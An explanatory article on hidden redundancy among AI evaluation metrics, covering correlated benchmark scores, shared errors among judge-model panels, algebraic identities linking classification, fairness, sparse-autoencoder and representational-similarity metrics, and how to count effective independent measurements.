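# Hidden redundancy and dependence among metrics in AI evaluation suites

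## Metric suites, redundant scores and the evidence they carry

A metric suite is a set of scores that researchers report together for the same AI models, or for the same methods of analysing models. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish suites to show that a new model improves on its rivals, and readers tend to take agreement among the scores as strong evidence. A metric's redundancy is the degree to which the other scores in its suite predict it. Redundancy is high in many suites, so ten good results may provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

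A table in Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, compares Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that interprets images and video for robots, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and several others. (The model card for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's successor, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), came out on 30 July 2026.) The table gives 19 numbers for each model. Four are averages of the other 15, so they add no information. Another four come from benchmarks that require the model to point to a place in an image, and Google's model scores higher than GPT-5 on all of them: 71.6 to 43.6, 48.5 to 23.5, 31.1 to 19.0 and 59.0 to 37.0. The remaining eleven come from benchmarks of questions about images and video, and GPT-5 scores higher on ten of them.

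These results perhaps amount to two findings, that Google's model points better and that GPT-5 answers questions better. Someone could argue for more, since the eleven question sets range from robot planning to reasoning over video, but hardly for 19. How the scores are counted also changes which model leads. Averaged over all 15 benchmarks, Google's model leads by 62.8 to 60.6. If the four pointing scores are first combined into a single entry, GPT-5 leads by 68.0 to 65.3.

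### The score matrix and correlation

Scores from two models are not enough to tell whether two benchmarks generally agree, so researchers build a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per metric. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers choose which results to publish (the Kimi K2.5 release had 43 rows of them), and only 23.3% of the cells held a score even after the researchers dropped the sparsest rows and columns. For *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) built a smaller and much fuller matrix, with 51 models and 12 benchmarks, for the kind of test in the Google report. They ran 159 of the missing evaluations themselves. The correlation between two columns in a score matrix depends on the models in its rows, called the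 model population, as well as on the two metrics.

The Pearson correlation between columns x and y measures how closely the points for the models lie along a straight line:

corr(x, y) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores of model i, and x̄ and ȳ are the column means. The result runs from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on one benchmark and 70, 71 and 90 on another. The Pearson correlation is 0.89, but the Spearman correlation is 1 because both benchmarks put the models in the same order.

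Navasardyan and Davtyan prefer rank correlation because their benchmarks differ in difficulty, with mean scores from 30 to 82. Differences in mean or spread alone don't affect Pearson correlation either, but ranks help when strong models' scores bunch near the maximum of an easy benchmark, which makes the relationship between benchmarks nonlinear. Two of the pointing tests in the Google report, RefSpatial and Where2Place, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 across 50 models (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.93).

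Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in one column that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% unexplained. The same measure, called R², can be used with several predictors at once. Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, each time leaving out one model and testing the prediction on it. Where2Place had an R² of 0.73, and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, had 0.32. RealWorldQA may be the more informative of the two, but Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a low R² can also come from random noise, which other benchmarks can't predict.

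### Where the dependence comes from

Some scores depend on each other through their formulas. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the "ER Score" is the mean of the pointing average and the question-answering average, whatever model is being tested. Readers can find this algebraic dependence from the definitions alone. A few suites document such dependence. *TRIAGE* (2026), a suite for systems that retrieve facts from a graph, includes a table of the relations among its metrics. The table separates weighted sums of other metrics from complementary pairs such as precision and recall, which are computed from the same sets of items but don't determine each other. It also lists correlations that the suite's designers expect but have not yet tested.

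Shared measurement is harder to spot. Two metrics with unrelated formulas may come from the same model runs, test items or grader, in which case one accident or bias affects both. In the Google report, a judge model (a language model that grades other models' output) marked the answers to the text-based questions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also one of the models compared in the table. Nothing in the report suggests that it graded unfairly. But if it did favour a certain style of answer, the bias would affect all the scores it gave, and their agreement would look like confirmation. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes the general point that agreement among evaluators is weaker corroboration when they share training data, prompts, rubrics or systematic errors.

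An example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, shows that computing several scores from the same runs can add little evidence. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. To score it, they keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and measure how well the original output is preserved. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed three such scores from the same runs of each circuit. One compares whole distributions of output probabilities, and the other two measure the margin between right and wrong answers. Under each score, some comparisons favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on fresh prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replaced signals, which change the conditions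 under which the circuit operates. A fault at that stage affects all three scores, so their agreement does not rule it out.

Two metrics with separate formulas, items and graders may still correlate because the capabilities they measure vary together across models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a strong correlation between SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Neither test's design requires this correlation. Laboratories that train models well on one kind of problem have usually trained them well on the other, but a model built for mathematics alone could score well on AIME and poorly on SWE-bench Verified. Such correlations are specific to the population of models measured. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a pair of benchmarks with a positive correlation across several thousand models and a negative one within a selected subset.

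A score matrix shows that scores correlate but not why, so evaluators have to separate the sources of correlation beforehand. Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to know whether capabilities themselves go together, so they kept one setting per model and one column per family of benchmarks. They argue that leaving in near-copies would have made the matrix look simple because of repeated measurement.

### Precision and breadth

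Whether redundancy is a fault depends on what the suite is meant to show. One example is the claim that Google's model is better at pointing than GPT-5. Where2Place has only 100 items, so a score of 59 has a standard error of about five points from the choice of items alone. A second pointing test with 200 new items is useful here even if it correlates highly with Where2Place, since two good measures of the same skill should agree. It makes the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on how independent the two tests' errors are.

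To support the claim that one model is better than another at six different things, a suite has to test all six. Six measures of pointing support the claim no better than one does. Even if they were all highly accurate and their errors were entirely independent, five of the six things would still be untested. A high correlation among the scores is at least a reason to check whether the suite measures more than one thing.

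*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) makes a similar distinction when combining scores from many sources. Listing one benchmark twice gives the same measurements extra weight without adding data, whereas a related benchmark can supply new measurements. Lin and Lin conclude that deciding how much evidence to collect is separate from deciding how much weight to give each part of it. Sha and Zhao make the corresponding point about test design. They use effective dimensionality, a number between 1 and the number of metrics that is low when most of the variation between models runs in one direction. It is 1.7 for the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They consider a low value a strength in a mathematics test but a problem in a test presented as comprehensive.

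Psychologists met both problems long ago. They cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly, and any single questionnaire item is a noisy sign of it, so they give several tests per trait. They also distinguish reliability, the share of a score's variation that a repeat of the measurement would reproduce, from construct validity, which is whether the score reflects the intended trait. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is still reliable. A scale mislabelled as a measure of height is also reliable, but its readings lack construct validity because they reflect weight.

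Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this to language models. Users care whether a model can do mathematics, and its score on a particular benchmark matters only as evidence of that ability. Each benchmark has its own defects, such as wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into the training data. But many benchmarks claim to measure mathematical reasoning, and Kearns argues that, by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements should improve the estimate. This argument requires the benchmarks' errors to be independent. If the same leaked questions helped a model on every benchmark, averaging the scores would not reduce the error.

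### The effective number of measurements

A short derivation shows how much shared error costs. Suppose k metrics all estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two metrics have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains k terms equal to v, one for each metric, and k(k − 1) terms equal to rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

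v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If n metrics had independent errors, the variance of their average would be v / n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the number of independent measurements that would be just as precise:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A suite of k metrics counts as k independent measurements when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. For six metrics whose errors correlate at 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so n = 6 / 5 = 1.2. They reduce the standard error by only 9% compared with a single metric, whereas six independent metrics would reduce it by 59%. Adding more metrics with the same correlation hardly helps, because n can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Even at r = 0.2, six metrics are equivalent to only three independent ones.

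Researchers have measured r most directly for panels of judge models, because they can identify each judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could raise that number only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The human majority may have been disputable on some of those items, and this method counts disagreement with it as an error shared by every judge. When the panel was unanimous,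 it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation, 0.206, among ten judges made from five open-weight models with two prompt formats each. By the same formula, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the variance of their mean vote is 2.85 times what it would be if they were independent. Ignoring this dependence can change conclusions. On samples of 100 comparisons from one category of a standard test set, a significance test that treated every vote as independent produced a winner in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each comparison as one observation. In mathematics, the two tests almost always agreed.

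The effective number of judges describes the width of an error bar and is a poor guide to which panel to trust. In the same study, three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.4 because their few errors often coincided, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 but was right less often, at 91.5%.

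Here r is the correlation between the metrics' errors, which a score matrix alone does not determine. Suppose six metrics measure the same ability, which has variance V across models, and each adds an error of variance v. The correlation between any two metrics across models is then (V + rv) / (V + v). If V is four times v and the errors are independent, this correlation is 0.8, and the six metrics provide as much evidence as six independent ones. If the models are all equally able, so that V is zero, and the errors correlate at 0.8, the correlation is also 0.8, but the six metrics are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. It is therefore easy to mistake a leaderboard correlation of 0.8 for r, and using it in the formula for the effective number of metrics can understate the evidence fivefold.

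The same caution applies to *EviDial* (2026), a study of whether correct predictions of depression rest on evidence in the patient's words. Five language-model protocols annotated 5,283 cells from 587 transcripts and agreed closely. *EviDial* calculates from the correlations among their ratings that they amount to 1.4 independent raters, and warns that their agreement does not prove independent confirmation. The warning is sound, but the figure cannot show that the raters share mistakes, because five perfect annotators would also agree completely and the same calculation would count them as one rater. The evidence on accuracy comes from a separate blind study of 120 cells, in which human annotators substantially agreed with the models' combined labels.

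The pointing benchmarks RefSpatial and Where2Place rank models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, but this correlation does not show whether their scores also contain the same errors. Checking that would require repeated runs with different prompts, random seeds and rules for reading the answers. Navasardyan and Davtyan say they would need the same kind of data to tell a distinctive benchmark from a noisy one, but developers' reports do not include it.

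## Metrics that determine each other by their formulas

Algebraic dependence between metrics is visible in their definitions, but it is easy to overlook because metrics with different names often come from different research communities. A suite that reports them side by side may not give their formulas.

### The confusion matrix

The confusion matrix of a yes-or-no classifier counts its four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), false positives (FP, or false alarms), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN, or misses). For a test set of known size, any three of the counts determine the fourth. The test set also fixes the base rate p, the share of cases that are really positive, so only two numbers can vary freely. A convenient pair is recall, the share of real positives that the classifier finds, and the false-positive rate, the share of real negatives that it flags by mistake.

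Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are positive. System A has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, so it finds 160 positives and misses 40. It wrongly flags 80 of the 800 negatives and correctly rejects the other 720. System B has a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| Metric | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.900 | 0.950 |
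| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.727 | 0.737 |
| Jaccard | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.571 | 0.583 |

The six metrics in the table reflect a single trade-off: System B raises 40 fewer false alarms than System A and misses 20 more positives. B scores higher on five of the six, but anyone who considers a miss more than twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer A. For tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

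F1 and Jaccard are even more closely related than the rest. Write E for the total number of errors, FP + FN. Then J = TP / (TP + E) and F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E). Adding 1 to J gives (2TP + E) / (TP + E), and dividing 2J by this gives F1:

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

For system A, F1 is 2 × 0.571 / 1.571 = 0.727. F1 rises whenever J rises, so the two metrics always rank systems the same way on any one set of cases.

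The identity between Jaccard and F1 holds for each set but not for averages over several sets. Suppose one program for outlining tumours has Jaccard scores of 1 and 0.1 on two scans, and another scores 0.5 on both. The first program has the higher mean Jaccard, 0.55 against 0.50. If each score is converted to F1 before averaging, the second has the higher mean, 0.67 against 0.59.

### When the algebra forces metrics apart

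Algebraic dependence can also make it impossible for several metrics to look good together. The best-known case concerns precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), and the miss rate (FNR), which is 1 minus recall. From the definition of precision, FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. As shares of all cases, FP equals (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate, and TP equals p × (1 − FNR). Substituting these gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

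FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For system A the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.1, as it should be.

The identity explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk scores had equal precision for both groups. Both were describing the same confusion matrices. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p / (1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false-positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica also found a lower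 miss rate for black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

The algebra rules out certain combinations of metrics, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and someone still has to choose among the remaining combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. In its worked example, lowering the threshold for one group makes that group's false-positive rate equal to the other's, at 26.9%. Since the base rates differ, the identity then requires precision or miss rates to differ too.

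Other fairness criteria conflict for similar reasons. Statistical parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) considers two groups with base rates of 0.33 and 0.10, and a classifier with a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 in both. The classifier flags 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. If recall is 0.3, the same as the false-positive rate, it flags 30% of each group, but only because its flags are unrelated to the outcome.

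*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) concludes that groups with equal error rates can have equal accuracy only if their base rates are equal. Accuracy is p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity, where p is the base rate. The one exception is therefore when recall equals specificity, since accuracy is then the same at every base rate. System A, with a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, would have an accuracy of 0.88 at a base rate of 20% and 0.85 at 50%.

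These proofs concern exact equality. With base rates of 20% and 22%, equal precision and equal miss rates would require false-positive rates of, for example, 10% and 11.3%, a gap that many people would accept. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites work on 18 real datasets in which the impossibility results often overstated the practical trade-offs. Other criteria are redundant because one implies the other. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) notes that a classifier which satisfies equalised odds (equal recall and equal false-positive rates) also satisfies equal opportunity (equal recall). Reporting that a classifier passes equal opportunity therefore adds no information if the report already says it passes equalised odds.

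Rearranging the identity also shows how strongly precision depends on the test set:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × recall / FPR

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is 8 for system A. In a population where 2% of cases are positive, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.14 instead of 0.667. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues from this that tools for predicting rare violence can't reach a useful precision with the features now available. It also defines the number of flagged defendants a court must detain to prevent one violent offence, which is 1 / precision, or about 7 here. A judge may find that number easier to grasp, but it is the same measurement as precision.

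### One number on two scales

Perplexity, a common score for language models, is also a restatement of another metric, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word (or part of a word) that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is exp(cross-entropy). The two always rank models the same way on a given text, but an improvement can look larger on one than on the other.

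*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), for example, studied the effects of pruning, or deleting some of a model's weights. In Gemma-2-2B with half the weights deleted, switching from uniform to uneven pruning across layers lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with one pruning method and from 141 to 98 with another. The first drop in perplexity is about 1.5 times the second, but cross-entropy, which is the natural log of perplexity, fell by about 0.36 in both cases.

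The Gini coefficient that credit analysts report for a scoring model equals 2 AUC − 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and therefore a Gini of 0, and an AUC of 0.8 gives a Gini of 0.6.

### Reconstruction metrics for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability suites contain less familiar identities of this kind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each of a model's internal activation vectors, x, with an output x̂ that is a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers report how close x̂ is to x using several metrics, including squared error, cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) and the ratio of their lengths.

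Expanding the square connects these three:

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − 2 x·x̂

Let r be the length ratio ‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖ and c the cosine, x·x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖). Dividing by ‖x‖² gives

relative squared error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the error is 1 + 0.81 − 1.71 = 0.10. The formula can also be written as (1 − c²) + (r − c)², which separates the error due to direction from the error due to length. For a given c, the error is smallest when r = c, so an SAE with imperfect directions has the lowest squared error when its vectors are slightly too short. A length ratio of 1 with c = 0.95 also gives an error of 0.10, so error and cosine together narrow the length ratio to two values but don't always determine which is correct.

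*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) allows a check of the identity, because it lists length ratio (r), cosine (c) and explained variance for four SAEs at each of three places in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE for the output of an attention layer has r = 0.914 and c = 0.891, which gives an error of 0.207. Its explained variance is 0.793, which also leaves 0.207 unexplained. For all four attention SAEs, the calculated error and the unexplained share agree to within 0.005. They agree less well in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, where the original SAE has a calculated error of 0.157 and an unexplained share of 0.133. The two need not match exactly, because the identity is exact for each activation but the table averages r and c over many activations. Explained variance also compares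 the error with the activations' spread around their mean, not with their length.

#### Explained variance and mean squared error

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over a dataset. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines explained variance as

explained variance = 1 − MSE / Var(x)

where Var(x) is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. On fixed data Var(x) is a constant, so explained variance is a linear function of MSE, and listing both adds nothing to a comparison of SAEs. In an audit of the widely used suite SAEBench, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the same signal-to-noise ratio for both, 14.2, as the identity predicts.

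*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* defines explained variance using Var(x − x̂) in place of MSE. This variance subtracts the average error vector before squaring, so an SAE whose output was always wrong by the same vector would have an explained variance of 1 despite a positive MSE. The two definitions agree only when the average error is zero.

The condition "on fixed data" matters more in practice. In the same study, SAEs for the unpruned Gemma-2-2B had an average MSE of 0.43 in the early layers and 14.3 in the late ones, while explained variance only fell from 0.90 to 0.87. Activations are much larger in late layers, so Var(x) is larger too. This makes MSE useless for comparing layers here, while explained variance is at least usable. Pruning also changes the activations. On the small model Pythia-70M, the pruning method SparseGPT led to higher explained variance than Wanda, another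 pruning method (0.903 vs. 0.871), but also slightly higher MSE (0.0204 vs. 0.0195). That would be impossible on one set of activations, but these are averages over layers in two differently pruned models.

#### Averaging over tokens

A more awkward discrepancy comes from the order in which a program divides and averages. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out in an online discussion that people were using two definitions of explained variance under one name:

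over the dataset: 1 − Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

per token: 1 − mean of (‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

Here i runs over tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, and x̄ is the mean activation. The first version is the linear function of MSE. The second, which SAEBench then used, gives more weight to tokens whose activations are close to the mean, and MSE does not determine it.

For example, two tokens might have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 1. One SAE has squared errors of 10 and 0.5 on them, and another has 12 and 0.1. The first SAE has the lower MSE (5.25 versus 6.05) and explains more of the variance over the dataset (0.90 versus 0.88). But the second explains more when explained variance is computed for each token and then averaged (0.89 versus 0.70).

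Heimersheim had run into this problem when comparing SAEs with k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of several thousand fixed points. When the same definition of explained variance was used for both, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. The initial comparison had used one definition for clustering and the other for SAEs, which made clustering appear to explain up to 90%, a figure that only the least sparse SAEs matched.

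For the SAEs that Heimersheim compared, the unexplained shares under the two definitions were roughly proportional, with a different ratio in each layer. The tables of Gupte and colleagues support this. Their "legacy" explained variance appears to be the per-token version, and its unexplained share is about 2.0 times the standard one for all four residual-stream SAEs and about 1.45 times for all four attention-output SAEs. The choice of definition therefore seldom changes which SAE scores best at one place in one model, but it can invalidate comparisons between places or between papers. Gupte and colleagues call the legacy formula incorrect, whereas Heimersheim had the impression that people regarded the two as alternatives. The ambiguity persists in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which prints the dataset formula and then describes the metric as "computed per token and aggregated".

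#### Loss scores

Another group of metrics measures what happens to the model when researchers substitute x̂ for x. They record the model's cross-entropy with the reconstruction (H\*), with the original activation (H₀) and with the activation set to zero (H_zero), and compute

loss score = (H_zero − H\*) / (H_zero − H₀)

For a given model, place and text, only H\* depends on the SAE, so the score is a linear function of cross-entropy. For the original residual-stream SAE of Gupte and colleagues, the score is (12.438 − 3.234) / (12.438 − 3.125), or 0.988.

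Normalising can also magnify rounding errors. Setting the attention output to zero raises the loss by only 0.047, from 3.125 to 3.172. Three of the four attention SAEs have losses of 3.125 or 3.141, and all these figures are consistent with rounding to the nearest 1/64. The 0.047 difference is the denominator of the normalised score and equals three rounding steps, so the only possible scores between 0 and 1 are 0.333 and 0.667. Two of the three SAEs score a perfect 1.000, almost certainly because of the rounding, and the third scores 0.667.

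Suites often add a score based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of predictions has moved. This score has the same form as the loss score, 1 − KL(with x̂) / KL(with zeros). If the original model had generated the test text, the expected rise in cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence, and the two scores would be the same. On ordinary text they are closely related but not identical. The two SAEs with a perfect loss score have KL scores of 0.824 and 0.821. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, one of three pruning methods gave Mistral-7B both its highest loss score and its lowest KL score.

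None of these identities involves sparsity, the number of learned directions that an SAE uses per activation. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a baseline that uses every principal component and so reconstructs activations perfectly. Every reconstruction metric therefore takes its best possible value, which makes these scores redundant with one another, while the baseline uses about as many components as the activation has dimensions.

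### Measures of similarity between networks

Neuroscientists compare networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), and machine-learning researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has nearly the same formula. Both methods compare the geometry of responses to the same M inputs in two networks, or in a network and a brain. RSA starts from a matrix D of distances between the responses to each pair of inputs, while CKA starts from a matrix K of similarities, usually inner products. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that one extra step makes the two methods largely equivalent.

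The proof is short. The squared distance between responses i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centring a matrix means adjusting it so that every row and column sums to zero. The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ along each column, so centring removes both. Centring D therefore leaves −2 times the centred K. Both methods then treat each network's matrix as one long vector and take the cosine between the two. Multiplying both matrices by −2 doesn't change the cosine.

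The equivalence requires squared Euclidean distances (or distances derived in the same way from another kernel), centring of both matrices, and comparison by cosine. Many uses of RSA do not meet these conditions. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the original version of RSA used Pearson correlation to build each matrix and Spearman correlation to compare them. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, explicitly excludes the Spearman versions.

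Omitting the centring step can change the score a great deal. Suppose a single neuron responds to three inputs with −1, 1 and 0 in one network and with 0, 0 and 1 in another. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 1 and 1 in the second. The cosine between these two sets of distances, which is the uncentred RSA score, is 2 / (√18 × √2), or 1/3. The centred responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0, and so is RSA with centring. Williams gives a similar example with two neurons and points out that uncentred RSA can't go below 1/3 for three points in a plane, so a score of 1/3 here is not a sign of weak similarity.

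Even when the conditions fail, the measures may agree on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated an analysis of brain scans with Spearman instead of Pearson RSA, and the two sets of results for individual brain regions correlated at 0.99. CKA also identified the same main regions. However, this agreement comes from one dataset, and the formulas don't guarantee it in others.

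*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, CKA and a third measure, SVCCA, depend only on the inner products between responses. Two networks with identical responses therefore get a perfect score on all three, even if their later layers use those responses differently. The measures are also sensitive to scale. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that rescaling or duplicating features changes how much each contributes to CKA. Suppose two networks contain the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance, but each network multiplies a different feature by ten. Linear regression could translate perfectly between the networks, yet their CKA would be 0.02. Their centred RSA would also be 0.02, but this would not independently confirm the CKA score.

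Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed another equivalence of this kind. A simple transformation converts between Procrustes shape distance, which is computed after rotating one set of responses to fit the other, and a measure called Bures similarity. The literature contains more than thirty similarity measures, so more such pairs probably exist.

### Counting the free quantities

A reader can look for algebraic dependence without knowing these results. The method is to write each metric as a function of the raw quantities behind it, such as counts, losses or vector lengths, then cross out the quantities that the test set or the model fixes and count the rest. If a suite has more metrics than free quantities, at least one metric depends on the others. The confusion matrix has two free quantities, so in a table of six metrics computed from it, at least four are redundant.

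Even a small set of metrics can be dependent. F1 and Jaccard are two metrics computed from two free quantities, but each determines the other. One way to test for dependence is to try changing one metric while holding the others fixed. Accuracy can change while recall stays fixed, because specificity can still vary, but F1 can't change while Jaccard stays fixed. For a large suite, the same test uses a matrix of derivatives, with a row for each metric and a column for each free quantity. The matrix's rank (the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others) is the number of metrics that can vary independently near a given point.

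Seven of the columns in Gupte and colleagues are MSE, explained variance, cosine, length ratio, cross-entropy, loss score and KL score. For SAEs at the same place in the same model, explained variance duplicates MSE and the loss score duplicates cross-entropy, which leaves five columns. Cosine and length ratio nearly determine the relative error, though not exactly after averaging, so the seven columns contain between four and five separate measurements. A duplicate can still be worth keeping if its scale is familiar.

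Counting the raw quantities is less helpful when there are many of them. CKA and RSA both depend on a matrix of inner products, which has 5,050 distinct entries for 100 inputs. Counting those entries would never reveal that the two measures are equivalent, which had to be shown by derivation.

Correlations in a score matrix are a poor substitute for checking the formulas, because an exact but curved relation can have a modest Pearson correlation. If ten language models have cross-entropies of 1 through 10, a range that could occur if some were barely trained, the Pearson correlation between cross-entropy and perplexity is 0.72. A straight line therefore explains only about half the variance, even though perplexity is an exact function of cross-entropy. The Spearman correlation does reveal the link, since both metrics rank the models identically and it equals 1.

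Ranks don't help when a metric depends on several others at once. At a base rate of 20%, accuracy is 0.2 × recall + 0.8 × specificity. If recall and specificity vary independently and by similar amounts across models, the correlation between accuracy and recall is only 0.24. The two would look almost unrelated in a table of pairwise correlations, even though recall and specificity together determine accuracy completely. Because the relation is linear, a regression of accuracy on both metrics would reveal it.

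Pearson and Spearman correlations can both be zero even when one metric exactly determines another. For example, three SAEs might all have a cosine of 0.95 on one activation, with length ratios of 0.85, 0.95 and 1.05. Their relative errors would be 0.1075, 0.0975 and 0.1075. The length ratio determines the error exactly at this cosine, but both correlations between them are zero.

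## Correlations among benchmark scores on public leaderboards

Benchmark scores can be strongly correlated even when no formula connects them. Sha and Zhao found a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between scores on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, across 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Researchers measure such statistical dependence by correlating pairs of benchmarks, predicting each benchmark from all the others, and calculating the effective dimensionality (ED) of the whole suite.

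### Pairs of benchmarks

All 15 pairwise correlations among the leaderboard's six benchmarks are positive, but some are weak. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about matters such as length and format, correlates at only 0.32 with MuSR, a set of questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. The correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro is unusually stable. Sha and Zhao recalculated it in seven subsets of the models, chosen by size or family, and got values from 0.88 (for models with at least 30 billion parameters) to 0.97. MMLU-Pro therefore adds little information about how these models rank if their BBH ranking is already known.

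The 12 robotics and spatial reasoning benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan studied are less alike. Across 51 models, the mean correlation is 0.487, and about half of the 66 pairs exceed 0.5. Despite this moderate average, two pairs are near-duplicates, with correlations above 0.85. RefSpatial and Where2Place, which both test pointing, correlate at 0.860. EmbSpatial, which tests where objects are from the viewer's position, and CV-Bench, which tests depth and counting, correlate at 0.876 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.93). At the other extreme, VSI-Bench, which consists of questions about video, and BLINK, which requires comparing several images, correlate at 0.002.

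This matters for the definition of redundancy in a study of models that read both images and text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, define a benchmark's redundancy as its average rank correlation with the others:

redundancy of benchmark i = Σ corr(i, j) / (m − 1), summed over the other m − 1 benchmarks

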